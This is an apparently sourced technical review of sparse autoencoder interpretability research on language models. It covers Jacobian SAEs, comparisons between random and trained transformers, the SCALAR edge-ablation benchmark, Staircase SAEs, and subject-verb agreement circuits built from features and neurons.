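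The gain in sparsity depends on λ. At low values the SAEs behave like ordinary ones, and above about 1 every measure of reconstruction gets worse. At some values in between, the Jacobian is much sparser and the model's loss is only slightly higher. Farnik and colleagues found the best compromise at about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and about 1 for Pythia-70M. As λ grows, almost all the degradation occurs in the output SAE.

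They measured the loss by replacing activations with each SAE's reconstruction and averaging the two scores. This tests the dictionaries but not the sparse connections between them, because the output SAE still encodes the true MLP output, which includes the contributions of all the small slopes. Thirty-one weak inputs could matter together even if none matters alone. Testing this requires removing them, and *SCALAR* (2025) later tested Jacobian SAEs by cutting connections.

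Slopes are also only guaranteed to be accurate for small changes, so Farnik and colleagues tested a large one. They lowered input features, whose median value was 2.5, by 1. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the slope almost exactly predicted the change in the output feature. In most of the exceptions, the output feature dropped out of the top 32 and fell to zero.

These exceptions matter more than their share suggests. Each input feature is paired with 32 active output features, so if about 2% of pairs independently behave this way, roughly half of all such changes to an input feature will switch off at least one output feature. Features with no entries in the Jacobian may then enter the top 32. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured both effects in ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Setting one feature to zero changed which features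 were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the squared change on average. Li's interventions are larger and pass through a whole block including attention, so the rates for one MLP may be lower. Still, a Jacobian between already active features can miss much of the change in the next dictionary's features.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

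Jacobian SAE features scored about as well as ordinary SAE features on automatic interpretability, across the odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410M and all layers of Pythia-70M. These similar scores are weak evidence that the features are meaningful, because Heap and colleagues found that features from random transformers often score about as well on the same test.

Random and trained models resemble each other more as model size grows. In Pythia-70M the random versions did noticeably worse than the trained model, whereas in Pythia-6.9B the curves overlapped. This may explain why earlier work on one-layer transformers found a clear difference.

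A random network can preserve the sparsity of text because a random weight matrix W turns a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, into Wx = (WD)z, which is the same combination along new directions. It may also create sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed vectors through a random two-layer MLP, SAEs could represent the outputs almost as sparsely when the inputs were Gaussian noise as when they were sparse combinations of features. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

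The interpretability of single features is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned. The connections between features might be more informative, since a random MLP has not been trained to combine features in useful ways.

### The Jacobian in trained and random models

Farnik and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on Pythia-410M and on a version with reinitialised parameters, and compared the Jacobians in layer 15 over 10 million tokens. They repeated the comparison in layer 3 of Pythia-70M. At both model sizes, the trained network had fewer entries above the thresholds than the reinitialised one with either kind of SAE, though the difference was modest with ordinary SAEs. Adding the penalty reduced the number of large entries in all the networks, but by a much larger fraction in the trained ones.

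Ordinary SAEs are not trained to produce sparse interactions, so the modest gap between their Jacobians in trained and random models must come from the networks or from how well the dictionaries suit them. If the features that SAEs find were the units in which the MLP computes, we would expect a large gap even without the penalty. Farnik and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAE features are only slightly better aligned with the computation than chance. They write in their abstract that sparsity "appears to be a property that LLMs learn through training".

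### Whether scale could produce the gap

Counts above a fixed threshold support that conclusion only if the slopes in the two networks are of comparable size. For example, suppose an MLP only multiplies its input by a constant c. If the input and output use the same dictionary, the slope from each active feature to its own copy is c. The other 992 slopes come only from overlap between features, which is typically about 1/√1024, or 0.03, for random directions in 1,024 dimensions.

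The wiring is one-to-one whether c is 1 or 0.1, but the count differs. With c = 1, about three quarters of the overlap terms exceed 0.01, so adding the 32 real connections gives a count of roughly 775. With c = 0.1, the overlap terms shrink to about 0.003 and almost none exceeds 0.01, so the count is about 33.

The larger effect of the penalty in trained networks could arise in the same way. Halving c from 1 to 0.5 lowers the count in this example by 29%, whereas halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 77%. A penalty that shrank all slopes by the same factor would therefore seem to work better in whichever network started with smaller slopes.

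A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the LessWrong post that announced the method, raised the problem of scale, giving the example of an MLP whose outputs simply get smaller during training. They added that stretching the activations along one feature's direction would also change the slopes without changing the computation. The post's author agreed with much of this and pointed to the norms in the paper's appendix, but those norms compare Jacobian SAEs with ordinary ones and don't test the comparison of trained and random networks. The author agreed that more data on that comparison would be good but did not consider it a central claim of the paper. The post suggests dividing each Jacobian, before counting, by a norm that depends mostly on its largest entries, but warns that this has its own problems.

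Slopes could plausibly be smaller after training because fewer neurons are active. Each slope is a sum over the MLP's neurons, and a neuron contributes little when its nonlinear function is flat. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* reports that about half of the neurons in T5-Base were active before training and 2.7% afterwards, which leaves about 18 times fewer terms in the sum. If the terms had random signs and kept their individual sizes, the typical slope would shrink by a factor of √18, or a little over four. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smoother function than ReLU, so the effect there could be much weaker. Any part of the gap between trained and random models that comes from this effect would show that training makes neurons less active, which is a different kind of sparsity from sparse interactions between features.

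If the random networks had smaller weights than the trained ones, scale could also hide part of a real difference between them. Heap and colleagues saw signs that weight size matters in such comparisons. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's original untrained weights did, especially in the larger models.

Even with matched variance, the neurons could differ in how often they are active. Shuffling the entries within each trained weight matrix would be a stricter control, because it keeps every weight, including the unusually large ones, and destroys only their arrangement. Farnik and colleagues did not run this control. They also did not test a partly random dictionary on a trained model, which Korznikov and colleagues did for ordinary SAEs. The simplest improvement would be to sort the 1,024 slopes by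 size and report how many make up, say, 90% of their total. This needs no new training, and the count does not change when all slopes shrink by the same factor.

### Whether the dictionaries differ more than the networks

Even on a scale-free measure, the random network's interactions could look denser than the trained network's if its SAE dictionaries were worse, because the Jacobian can look sparse only if the SAEs find the right directions.

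Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide evidence that dictionaries for random networks are less reliable. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data but different random starting points, and checked whether each feature reappeared in the other runs. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7. In the trained model, about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of runs. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features was far smaller, even though the features could still score highly on automatic interpretability.

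Cosines do not depend on vector length, so the objection about scale does not apply to this difference between trained and random networks. The difference does complicate the Jacobian result, however. If an SAE on a random network finds a different set of directions in each run, most of those sets will be poor units for describing the MLP, and the slopes between their directions may be dense for that reason. The Jacobian gap would then still reflect something learned, a set of directions that SAEs can find reliably, but it would be weak evidence about how many of those directions interact.

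### Whether the penalty sparsifies the model or the autoencoders

Another commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the method sparsifies the autoencoders' computation rather than the language model's, and asked why not prune the model's weights instead. No one in the thread replied to the comment.

Testing the hypothesis means looking for a basis in which a fixed network is sparse, so it is appropriate that the penalty changes only the autoencoders. In the formula for J, training adjusts only E and D, while W₁, W₂ and φ′(z) belong to the language model. Pruning would change the network itself, and would look for sparsity among its neurons when the features may lie in other directions. A more serious concern is that a flexible enough pair of dictionaries could make almost any MLP look sparse.

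The dictionaries have to reconstruct the activations well with 32 features per token, which limits that flexibility by ruling out most choices of direction. Also, if the penalty could produce sparsity regardless of the network, it should work as well on random transformers as on trained ones, and Farnik and colleagues found that it does not. This random control is the best available answer to the objection, but it is still subject to the doubts about scale and about the dictionaries.

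The loss also does not require the output features to be computable from the input features, because during training the MLP receives the true input x rather than the input SAE's reconstruction x̂. Farnik and colleagues used x because training was otherwise unstable and because this keeps both SAEs on the activations the model really uses. An output feature may therefore depend partly on the error term x − x̂, and the Jacobian does not count that dependence. The penalty could in principle lower the slopes by shifting information into the error term, as long as the reconstruction suffers little.

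Li found more direct evidence that interactions depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. Li trained ordinary TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M from several random starting points and compared the Jacobians, or tables of slopes, between their features. Matching features one-to-one between two runs recovered 22% of the squared size of a table. Matching each feature to a combination of several features raised this to 57%. The model was the same in every run, so the interactions measured with one pair of autoencoders depend partly on that pair.

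The switching of features between layers also seems to come partly from the dictionaries. Li predicted which features would become active or inactive after an intervention, and wrote the predicted feature values back into Pythia-70M while it chose between singular and plural verbs. These values were closer to the actual ones than a prediction that kept the original set of active features, but they predicted the effect on the model's output less accurately, with an average error of 0.285 logits against 0.146. Inside the model, a change in the SAE's error term cancels much of the switching.

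### One MLP at a time, in small models

Showing that one MLP has a sparse Jacobian is a weaker result than showing that the whole network is sparsely wired. Any single linear map has one-to-one connections between its singular vectors, and the MLP is close to linear in terms of SAE features. The result is still not trivial, because the same dictionaries must reconstruct the activations sparsely and work across millions of tokens, on which different neurons are active. But each dictionary has to suit only this one MLP. The features of its output are not the input features of the next MLP, which reads a residual stream that also contains the output of attention and of all earlier layers.

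Joining such pieces into a longer diagram would require further connections, and errors could build up. Li used SAE features at the midpoint to predict the effect of an intervention across two blocks of Pythia-70M. The median error was 88% of the size of the true change. Calculating the slope through both blocks in the residual stream, without converting to features halfway, gave an error of about 5%. Most of the difference came from discarding the middle SAE's error term during the conversion to features. Li used ordinary SAEs, but the penalty used by Farnik and colleagues does not reduce the error term.

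The random control is also limited to one layer in each of two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. It is unknown whether the difference in Jacobians would shrink in larger models, as the difference in interpretability did.

No one seems to have replicated the results on newer models. Most of these models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron's value is a product of two functions of the input, aᵢ = σ(gᵢ)uᵢ. The formula for the Jacobian has to change, and Farnik and colleagues expected that change to be fairly easy. A LessWrong commenter was less sure that the results would carry over, because there is some evidence that transcoders work less well on gated MLPs.

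The closest recent work, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many of the transcoders' features were near copies of single MLP neurons, and in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models these copies made up more than half of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's slopes matched the MLP's mainly where the transcoder's features copied neurons. Keeping only the most active neurons, with no learned dictionary, matched the MLP's slopes at least as well as the transcoder did across the late layers.

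A sparse substitute can therefore reproduce an MLP's output without reproducing how that output depends on the input. Jacobian SAEs avoid this error because they take the slopes from the model's own MLP. For gated models, though, Shabalin and Piotrowski's result makes the neurons a natural baseline, and a Jacobian SAE would have to show sparser interactions than the neurons do at the same loss.

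## Cutting connections between dictionaries in a toy model and GPT-2

The Jacobian experiments measured the weak connections between features but did not cut them. In November 2025 six researchers published *SCALAR*, a benchmark that scores a pair of SAEs by how much the model's predictions worsen as the connections between them are cut. They compared ordinary TopK SAEs, the Jacobian SAEs of the previous section, and a new design called Staircase SAEs, in which later layers reuse features from earlier ones.

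### How the benchmark works

The main test model is a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's writing. Each ordinary SAE has 512 features, so a pair of SAEs has 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible edges. The researchers estimate the strength of every edge with integrated gradients at 576 points in the training data, then rank the edges by the root mean square of these estimates.

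They then keep the n strongest edges and cut the rest. For each downstream feature, they zero every upstream feature without an edge to it, run the model from the first SAE to the second, and record only that downstream feature's value. A downstream feature with no edges left stays at zero. They then decode all the recorded values and run the rest of the model. They measure the damage as the KL divergence between the original and cut models' predictions, averaged over 50 prompts.

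Repeating this for 35 values of n, from 1 to 262,144, gives an ablation curve of KL divergence against the number of edges kept. The area under the curve is the absolute score, and lower is better. The relative score is the same area divided by the number of possible edges.

Take two invented SAE pairs, A and B, with 1,000 possible edges each:

| Edges kept | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
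| KL divergence, pair A | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 542.5 |
| KL divergence, pair B | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 512 |

Pair A reaches a KL divergence of 1 with 10 edges, while pair B needs about 85. Pair A therefore gives the sparser graph, but pair B scores better because 90% of the horizontal axis lies between 100 and 1,000 edges. B is more accurate over most of that range because its SAEs reconstruct the activations better. In the real benchmark, the first 1,024 edges take up 0.4% of the axis, and half the axis lies beyond 131,072 edges, so the score depends very little on graphs small enough to read.

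Dictionary size also affects the scores. Small dictionaries get a good absolute score even when their connections are dense, because they have few edges in total. Dividing by the number of possible edges corrects for this but lets useless features improve the score. Suppose someone doubles the size of both dictionaries by adding features that are never active. The number of possible edges grows fourfold, and if the curve still ends at the same n, the relative score falls by 75% although the computation is the same.

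### Jacobian SAEs in the toy model

For each MLP in the toy model, the researchers trained Jacobian SAEs at twelve penalty strengths and used the strength that gave the best score. This score was 24.5% lower than with TopK SAEs in the second layer and 9.6% lower in the third, but 14% higher in the last. In the first layer it was seven times as high, though both scores there were tiny.

*SCALAR* reports an overall improvement of 8.54%, but this figure seems to come from an addition error. The table of scores lists the first two layers in units of 10,000 and the last two in units of 100,000, and adding the printed numbers without converting them gives exactly 8.54%. In common units, the totals are about 348,000 for TopK SAEs and 345,000 for Jacobian SAEs, an improvement of about 1%.

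The penalty had a larger effect than the small total suggests. The researchers also compared the cut model with the uncut model in which both SAEs' reconstructions replace the activations, so that reconstruction errors matter much less. On this measure, the strongest penalty lowered the score in the third layer by 91%. But it also made the dictionaries much worse, and the score against the original model rose to 2.6 times that of TopK SAEs. A pair of SAEs that passed on no information would need no edges, so a low score against the model with reconstructed activations means little when the reconstruction is poor.

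In the last layer, none of the twelve penalty strengths improved either score. This is a reason for caution about the previous section's comparison of trained and random Pythia models, which Farnik and colleagues made in layer 15 of 24 and layer 3 of 6. Both layers are near the middle of their networks, and the middle is where the penalty works in the toy model.

### Features that every dictionary learns again

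A direction that an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there until something cancels it. Researchers usually train one SAE per layer, so each SAE has to relearn the directions that persist from earlier layers. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) looked for these repeated features in public SAEs for GPT-2 small by correlating feature values over 10 million tokens. One feature for words about panic and fear appeared in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers.

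If both dictionaries represented a persistent direction by a single feature, copying it would need only one edge. If they split the direction differently, copying it can need many more. Suppose the upstream SAE has three features for the word "of", one for each of three topics, and the downstream SAE has four, one for each of four positions in a sentence. Any topic can occur with any position, so there may be 12 edges between them, even though the model only copies the direction from one layer to the next. If the two layers shared a dictionary, three edges would be enough.

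Estimates of how common copies are depend on how features are matched. Balcells and colleagues counted two features as a match only if their correlation was at least 0.95. By that standard, more than half of the features in each layer had no match in the next, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most residual stream features change relatively little between layers. Balcells and colleagues also looked for the unmatched features in the next SAE's error term. They found no sign of them there and suspect that the features split or merged with others.

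Sharing a dictionary across layers doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream of all layers at once, and it had similar reconstruction error and a similar effect on the model's loss to separate SAEs. Crosscoders, whose features can read from and write to several layers, are another remedy. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that one version reached a lower loss than per-layer SAEs with the same total number of features, but at large scale the crosscoder needed about twice as much training computation to match the per-layer SAEs' loss.

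### Staircase SAEs

A Staircase SAE reconstructs each layer separately but shares features across layers. The SAE for the first position uses a block of n features, the SAE for the second uses those and n new ones, and so on. All the SAEs use the same two weight matrices, so they have only about 1.5% more parameters in total than separate SAEs of width n. Each layer has its own biases, which can switch off features that are not needed there. In the toy model, 55–75% of the features active at a given layer came from earlier blocks.

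This reuse depends on training the shared features for several layers at once. In a variant where each layer could adjust only its own new block, later layers hardly used the earlier features, and the SAEs did worse than ordinary ones. If features passed through the network unchanged, the earlier features should have worked in later layers without adjustment. It is more likely that the directions change slightly from layer to layer and that a shared feature is a compromise between them.

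The researchers tested Staircase SAEs on both sides of an MLP together with its skip connection (the "MLP block" below) and across whole transformer blocks. Jacobian SAEs are impractical for whole blocks because attention connects all token positions. For GPT-2 small, the full Jacobian of one attention layer would take about 2.25 terabytes of memory. The table shows how the scores of Staircase SAEs differ from those of TopK SAEs. Its last column gives the change in relative score that would result if the two ablation curves were identical.

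| Location | Possible edges vs TopK | Absolute score | Relative score | Relative score, identical curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, MLP block 0 | 2× | −55% | −78% | −50% |
| Toy, MLP block 1 | 2× | +2% | −49% | −50% |
| Toy, MLP block 2 | 2× | +7% | −47% | −50% |
| Toy, MLP block 3 | 2× | +10% | −45% | −50% |
| Toy, transformer block 0 | 2× | −7% | −53% | −50% |
| Toy, transformer block 1 | 6× | +65% | −73% | −83% |
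| Toy, transformer block 2 | 12× | +107% | −83% | −92% |
| Toy, transformer block 3 | 20× | +126% | −89% | −95% |
| GPT-2, MLP block 1 | 2× | +6% | −47% | −50% |
| GPT-2, MLP block 6 | 2× | +9% | −46% | −50% |
| GPT-2, MLP block 11 | 2× | +56% | −22% | −50% |

*SCALAR* reports overall improvements in the relative score of 59.67% for the toy model's MLP blocks and 63.15% for its transformer blocks. Both totals mix units in the same way as the total for Jacobian SAEs, and the corrected figures are 52% and 72%. On the absolute score, the published figures for Staircase SAEs are 19% better for MLP blocks and 29% worse for transformer blocks. The corrected figures are about 3% better and 64% worse.

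Nearly all of the relative improvement comes from dividing by the number of possible edges. Staircase SAEs have 2 to 20 times as many possible edges as TopK SAEs, but the researchers stopped every toy-model curve at 262,144 edges, which is 5% of the Staircase SAEs' possible edges in the last transformer block. An SAE pair with the same number of possible edges as the Staircase pair and the same curve as the TopK pair would get a 95% better relative score there. The Staircase SAEs' score was 89% better, because their curve was worse than the TopK pair's. Block 0 is the only block where they scored better than they would have with the TopK pair's curve.

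The weak absolute scores don't show that duplicated features are harmless either. If sharing cut the average number of edges per feature from 12 to 3, as in the example of the word "of", a dictionary of 512 features would have about 4,600 fewer edges. That is less than 2% of the horizontal axis, so the area would hardly change unless the curve is very steep at that end.

### GPT-2 small

For GPT-2 small, *SCALAR* reports a relative improvement of 38.7%, this time with consistent units. The improvement is still less than the 50% that identical curves would give, and the total absolute score is 23% worse. In a blind comparison of 1,000 features from each kind of SAE, human judges preferred the TopK features 348 times and the Staircase features 342 times, so sharing does not seem to make individual features harder to interpret.

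The GPT-2 curves provide little evidence about how many edges the model needs. Each TopK SAE has 24,576 features, so there are 604 million possible edges between two SAEs, but the researchers tested only up to one million, or about 41 per downstream feature. They used three prompts and only a few values of n. *SCALAR* plots the curves but doesn't state how many edges correspond to any given KL divergence. Dividing the area under each curve by one million gives its average KL divergence, which is between 6.1 and 8.3 for TopK SAEs and between 6.5 and 10.3 for Staircase SAEs.

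These values are very large. If GPT-2 gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability, the KL divergence from its normal predictions would be about 8, assuming those predictions have an average entropy of roughly 3. Over most of the range, the benchmark compares two models whose predictions are close to useless. One reason the predictions are so poor is that the second SAE has to rebuild the whole residual stream, so cutting an edge can delete information that would otherwise bypass the MLP. In the toy model, the average heights are lower, between 0.4 and 1.4 for TopK SAEs across MLP and transformer blocks, but more than half of all the edges are kept in half of the range being averaged.

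### Learning which connections to keep

*SCALAR* cuts connections only after the dictionaries are trained. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, by the LessWrong user jacobcd52, cuts them during training, so that the features adapt to having few inputs, and does this for all six layers of Pythia-70M. Each layer gets an SAE for the attention output and a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the MLP and also writes to later layers.

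The strength of a connection is its virtual weight, the product of the upstream feature's output direction and the downstream feature's input direction. In matrix form,

V = W_enc(downstream) · W_dec(upstream)

with extra factors when the path runs through attention. A second matrix M of the same shape contains only zeros and ones, and the downstream features are

F(downstream) = σ( Σ (M ⊙ V) F(upstream) )

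where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, σ is the activation function, and the sum runs over all earlier dictionaries. Training adjusts M along with the dictionaries and penalises every connection that stays on. Other terms of the loss keep the reconstructions accurate and hold the sparse features close to those of an ordinary forward pass.

This is a stricter form of sparsity than a Jacobian penalty produces. Missing connections are exactly zero rather than just small, and M is fixed, so a feature's possible inputs do not change from one sentence to the next. The diagram is incomplete, though, because it takes the attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model, and every feature receives an unrestricted contribution from the residual stream at the start of the network.

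In the run that jacobcd52 examined most closely, the median feature had about 100 connections. One feature in the third attention layer, active on capitalised words after "of", had 169 out of a possible 16,384, or about 1%. Most of the 169 upstream features seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts. The dictionaries had split one useful direction into many features, and the penalty on connections did not cause these to merge. If they were merged, the capitalised-word feature might need only a few inputs.

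Reconstruction got worse as the number of connections fell. But it was poor even with all connections in place, because the sparse version drops the error terms and each layer's errors carry over to the next. Many features also stopped activating during training. Almost as many did in ordinary dictionaries trained the same way, which suggests a problem with the basic setup. The post describes the results as ambiguous and predicts obvious gains in interpretability only below about 20 connections per feature.

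### How much density is left

Training dictionaries separately clearly creates some unnecessary edges. The 169 inputs of the "of" feature are the best direct example, and they show that penalising connections does not automatically remove this duplication. Nobody has measured how many edges would remain in a larger model if each persistent direction had one feature for all layers. By Balcells and colleagues' strict standard, more than half of the features in each layer are new, and the model has to compute them from earlier activations.

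A few of the new features seem to have very simple inputs. In GPT-2, a feature for mentions of Estonia was almost never active unless two features in the previous layer were also active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. However, Balcells and colleagues found such patterns by searching for them, and correlations are only weakly related to the effects of ablation. Very many pairs of features could also interact. Between two middle layers, about 14% of all pairs were active together more than ten times in 10 million tokens, or roughly 3,400 upstream features for each downstream one.

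The TopK rule also adds density that does not come from the model, because features can displace one another from the top k. In SAEs that keep every positive value instead, Li found that features switching on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change after an ablation, far less than in TopK SAEs. *SCALAR* used TopK SAEs throughout and computed each downstream feature in a separate run with different inputs removed, so some of the damage it measured may come from TopK selecting the wrong features.

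Li's comparison of training seeds suggests that different dictionaries share much of their underlying structure. Combinations of all the features in one pair of SAEs recovered 85% of the squared size of the connections between another pair's active features. Combinations of only the first pair's active features recovered 47%, and most of the missing part involved features just below the top-k cutoff. The same interactions in the model can therefore appear as different edges, depending on which features are above the cutoff.

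Neither *SCALAR* nor jacobcd52 reports a control run on a model with random weights. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised transformers tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. Such features might pass from layer to layer almost one-to-one, in which case a random model could even need fewer edges than a trained one.

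## Subject-verb agreement circuits made of SAE features and of neurons

The experiments above tried to describe a model's interactions on all kinds of text at once. A circuit for a single task is easier to describe, because it only has to cover the parts of the network that matter for that task. The best-studied case is subject-verb agreement in English. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. It has to detect that "keys" is plural, move that information to the last token, and use it to favour plural verbs.

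In 2024, Marks and colleagues found small circuits for subject-verb agreement made of SAE features, and much larger ones made of neurons. In 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that neuron circuits can be about as small as SAE circuits if you count different neurons and rank them by a different method.

### Building a circuit from SAE features

The benchmark has four kinds of sentence, in which the model has to choose a verb after a plain subject ("The parents"), inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), after a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") or after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). Every sentence has a counterpart in which the verb's subject has the opposite grammatical number. The metric m is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms.

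Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features each on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. An SAE's reconstruction plus its error term exactly equals the original activation vector, so the feature values and error term can replace that vector in the computation without changing the model's output. Each node of the circuit is either one feature at one token position or one entire error term at one position.

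To find out how much a node matters, one could overwrite its value a with its value in the twin sentence, run the rest of the model and record the change in m. This change is the node's indirect effect. Doing this separately for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate it:

effect of node ≈ (a in twin − a in original) × average slope of m with respect to a

This is integrated gradients, with a path between the twins instead of from zero. Using a single slope takes less compute, but it underestimated the effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. The circuit includes nodes whose mean effect over the dataset exceeds a threshold, usually 0.1 for the circuits Marks and colleagues drew.

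The estimate for an edge from node u to node d uses the chain rule:

effect of edge ≈ (u in twin − u in original) × (slope of d with respect to u) × (slope of m with respect to d)

If u changes by 2 between the twins, d changes by 0.5 per unit of u, and m changes by 0.3 per unit of d, the edge has an effect of 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. For edges between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, the method subtracts any effect that passes through attention or the MLP, since those paths have their own edges. The usual threshold for edges was 0.01. Two features u and d can interact strongly and still have no edge in the circuit if d has little effect on the verb.

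### Error terms in the Pythia-70M circuits

Marks and colleagues tested circuits of many sizes on held-out sentences by mean-ablating every node outside the circuit from layer 2 onwards. In feature circuits, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of it. Sparse activation alone doesn't explain the small number of features, because about 1,900 features are active on a typical token across all the dictionaries, by the averages in their evaluation of the SAEs, and each sentence has several tokens. They also tested completeness by ablating nodes in the circuit itself. Eliminating the preference took a few nodes in a feature circuit but hundreds in a neuron circuit.

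However, the count of 100 nodes includes error terms, each of which is a vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they repeated the test without the error terms. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, while removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach.

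The error terms account for only 1–15% of the variance, but variance is a poor guide to their importance. Replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction in a single layer raises the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58, compared with 0.06 to 0.15 for an MLP output and 0.01 to 0.05 for an attention output. The residual stream is the only path to later layers, so they lose whatever its SAE drops. At least part of the model's processing of grammar therefore depends on the error terms, which the circuit leaves uninterpreted.

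The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand covers much less of the behaviour. It has 86 nodes and handles agreement after a relative clause. Some of its features detect the number of the subject and directly promote matching verb forms. Others respond to the start of the relative clause and help move the number information to its end. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares over 85% of its features with this one, which suggests that the model treats the two structures similarly. But the faithfulness of the 86-node circuit is only 0.21, so 79% of the preference depends on nodes outside it. This low score is hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance. That finding is an average over four kinds of sentence, and relative clauses may need more nodes than the others, but Marks and colleagues do not explain the difference.

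The faithfulness test also provides no information about the edges, because it ablates nodes and leaves every connection between the remaining nodes in place. The 86 nodes form up to 3,655 pairs, and the edge threshold only determines which pairs the diagram shows as connected.

The paper's most practical result also depends only on the circuit's nodes, not on the connections between them. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. They inspected the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and removed them. On biographies balanced by gender, its accuracy on profession rose from 62% to 88%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance.

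### Neurons before the down-projection

In their comparison, Marks and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of the vectors that the SAEs reconstruct, such as one of the 512 entries of an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues instead use the MLP activations, which come before the MLP's second matrix, the down-projection. When one of these neurons is active, the down-projection adds a multiple of its output direction to the residual stream, which usually changes every coordinate of the MLP's output a little. A computation that uses one neuron can therefore appear to use hundreds of output coordinates.

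Arora and colleagues ran the agreement benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each. For each kind of sentence, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 other pairs. The hundredfold advantage of MLP activations over MLP outputs came from ranking with integrated gradients, but the resulting circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. Ranking with a newer method, RelP, closed this gap and reduced the circuits to about 200 neurons, with nearly ideal faithfulness and completeness. MLP activations had the same advantage over outputs in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

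The 200 neurons are not a circuit that works by itself, because the ablation in this test overwrites only MLP neurons and all the attention heads run as usual, whereas Marks and colleagues also ablated attention outputs and the residual stream. A faithfulness near 1 here means that the 200 neurons account for the MLPs' contribution to the choice of verb.

### How RelP assigns credit

In a deep network, the slope of the output with respect to an early activation can be a very noisy guide to that activation's effect. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, address this with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers and other networks. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach independently. The model runs forward as normal. On the way back, RelP computes slopes as if parts of each nonlinear operation were constants,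 fixed at their values on the current input:

| Operation | Formula | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / √(mean of x² + small constant) | the divisor is constant |
| SiLU, Llama's nonlinear function | x · σ(x) | σ(x) is constant |
| Attention | sum of A · v over earlier tokens | the attention weights A are constant |
| Product of gate and input in the MLP | g · u | both slopes are halved |

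The rule for SiLU matters most where the function is flat. At x = −1.28, SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 and its slope is zero, so multiplying the slope by the input gives the input zero credit. The rule instead holds σ(x) fixed at 0.22, so the credit is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which equals the output.

The halving prevents double counting. If g = 3 and u = 2, their product is 6. The slope with respect to g is 2 and the slope with respect to u is 3, so each factor gets a credit of 6, for a total of 12. Halving both slopes gives each factor a credit of 3, for a total of 6, matching the product. With these rules, the credit adds up correctly from layer to layer after a single backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten.

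Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's estimates with the true effects of overwriting activations on 100 prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for estimates from ordinary slopes. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing which earlier token a head attends to. Some neurons may matter only through this effect, and RelP's graphs omit the corresponding edges. Choosing where to attend is part of the agreement task, because information must travel from the subject to the last token.

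RelP alone does not make neurons competitive with features on Pythia-70M. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it to repeat Marks and colleagues' experiment on three of the four kinds of sentence. The neuron circuits improved somewhat, but they still needed about 1,500 neurons for half the performance, while about 100 features were enough for most of it. Their neurons were coordinates of the outputs, as in the original experiment, so the switch to MLP activations probably explains most of the difference in Llama. But the models also differ in size and MLP design, and none of the three papers tests MLP activations on Pythia-70M.

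### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence from a larger model, Pythia-1B. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, they studied agreement across prepositional phrases using MLP activations and RelP. They took the neurons that RelP ranked highly, added a few by hand, and pruned the redundant ones, which left a circuit of 18 neurons and one layer-13 attention head. Ten of the neurons are at the subject's position in layers 1 to 12, and most of these respond more strongly to plural nouns. The other eight are at the last token in layers 14 and 15, where some favour the correct verb form and some oppose it.

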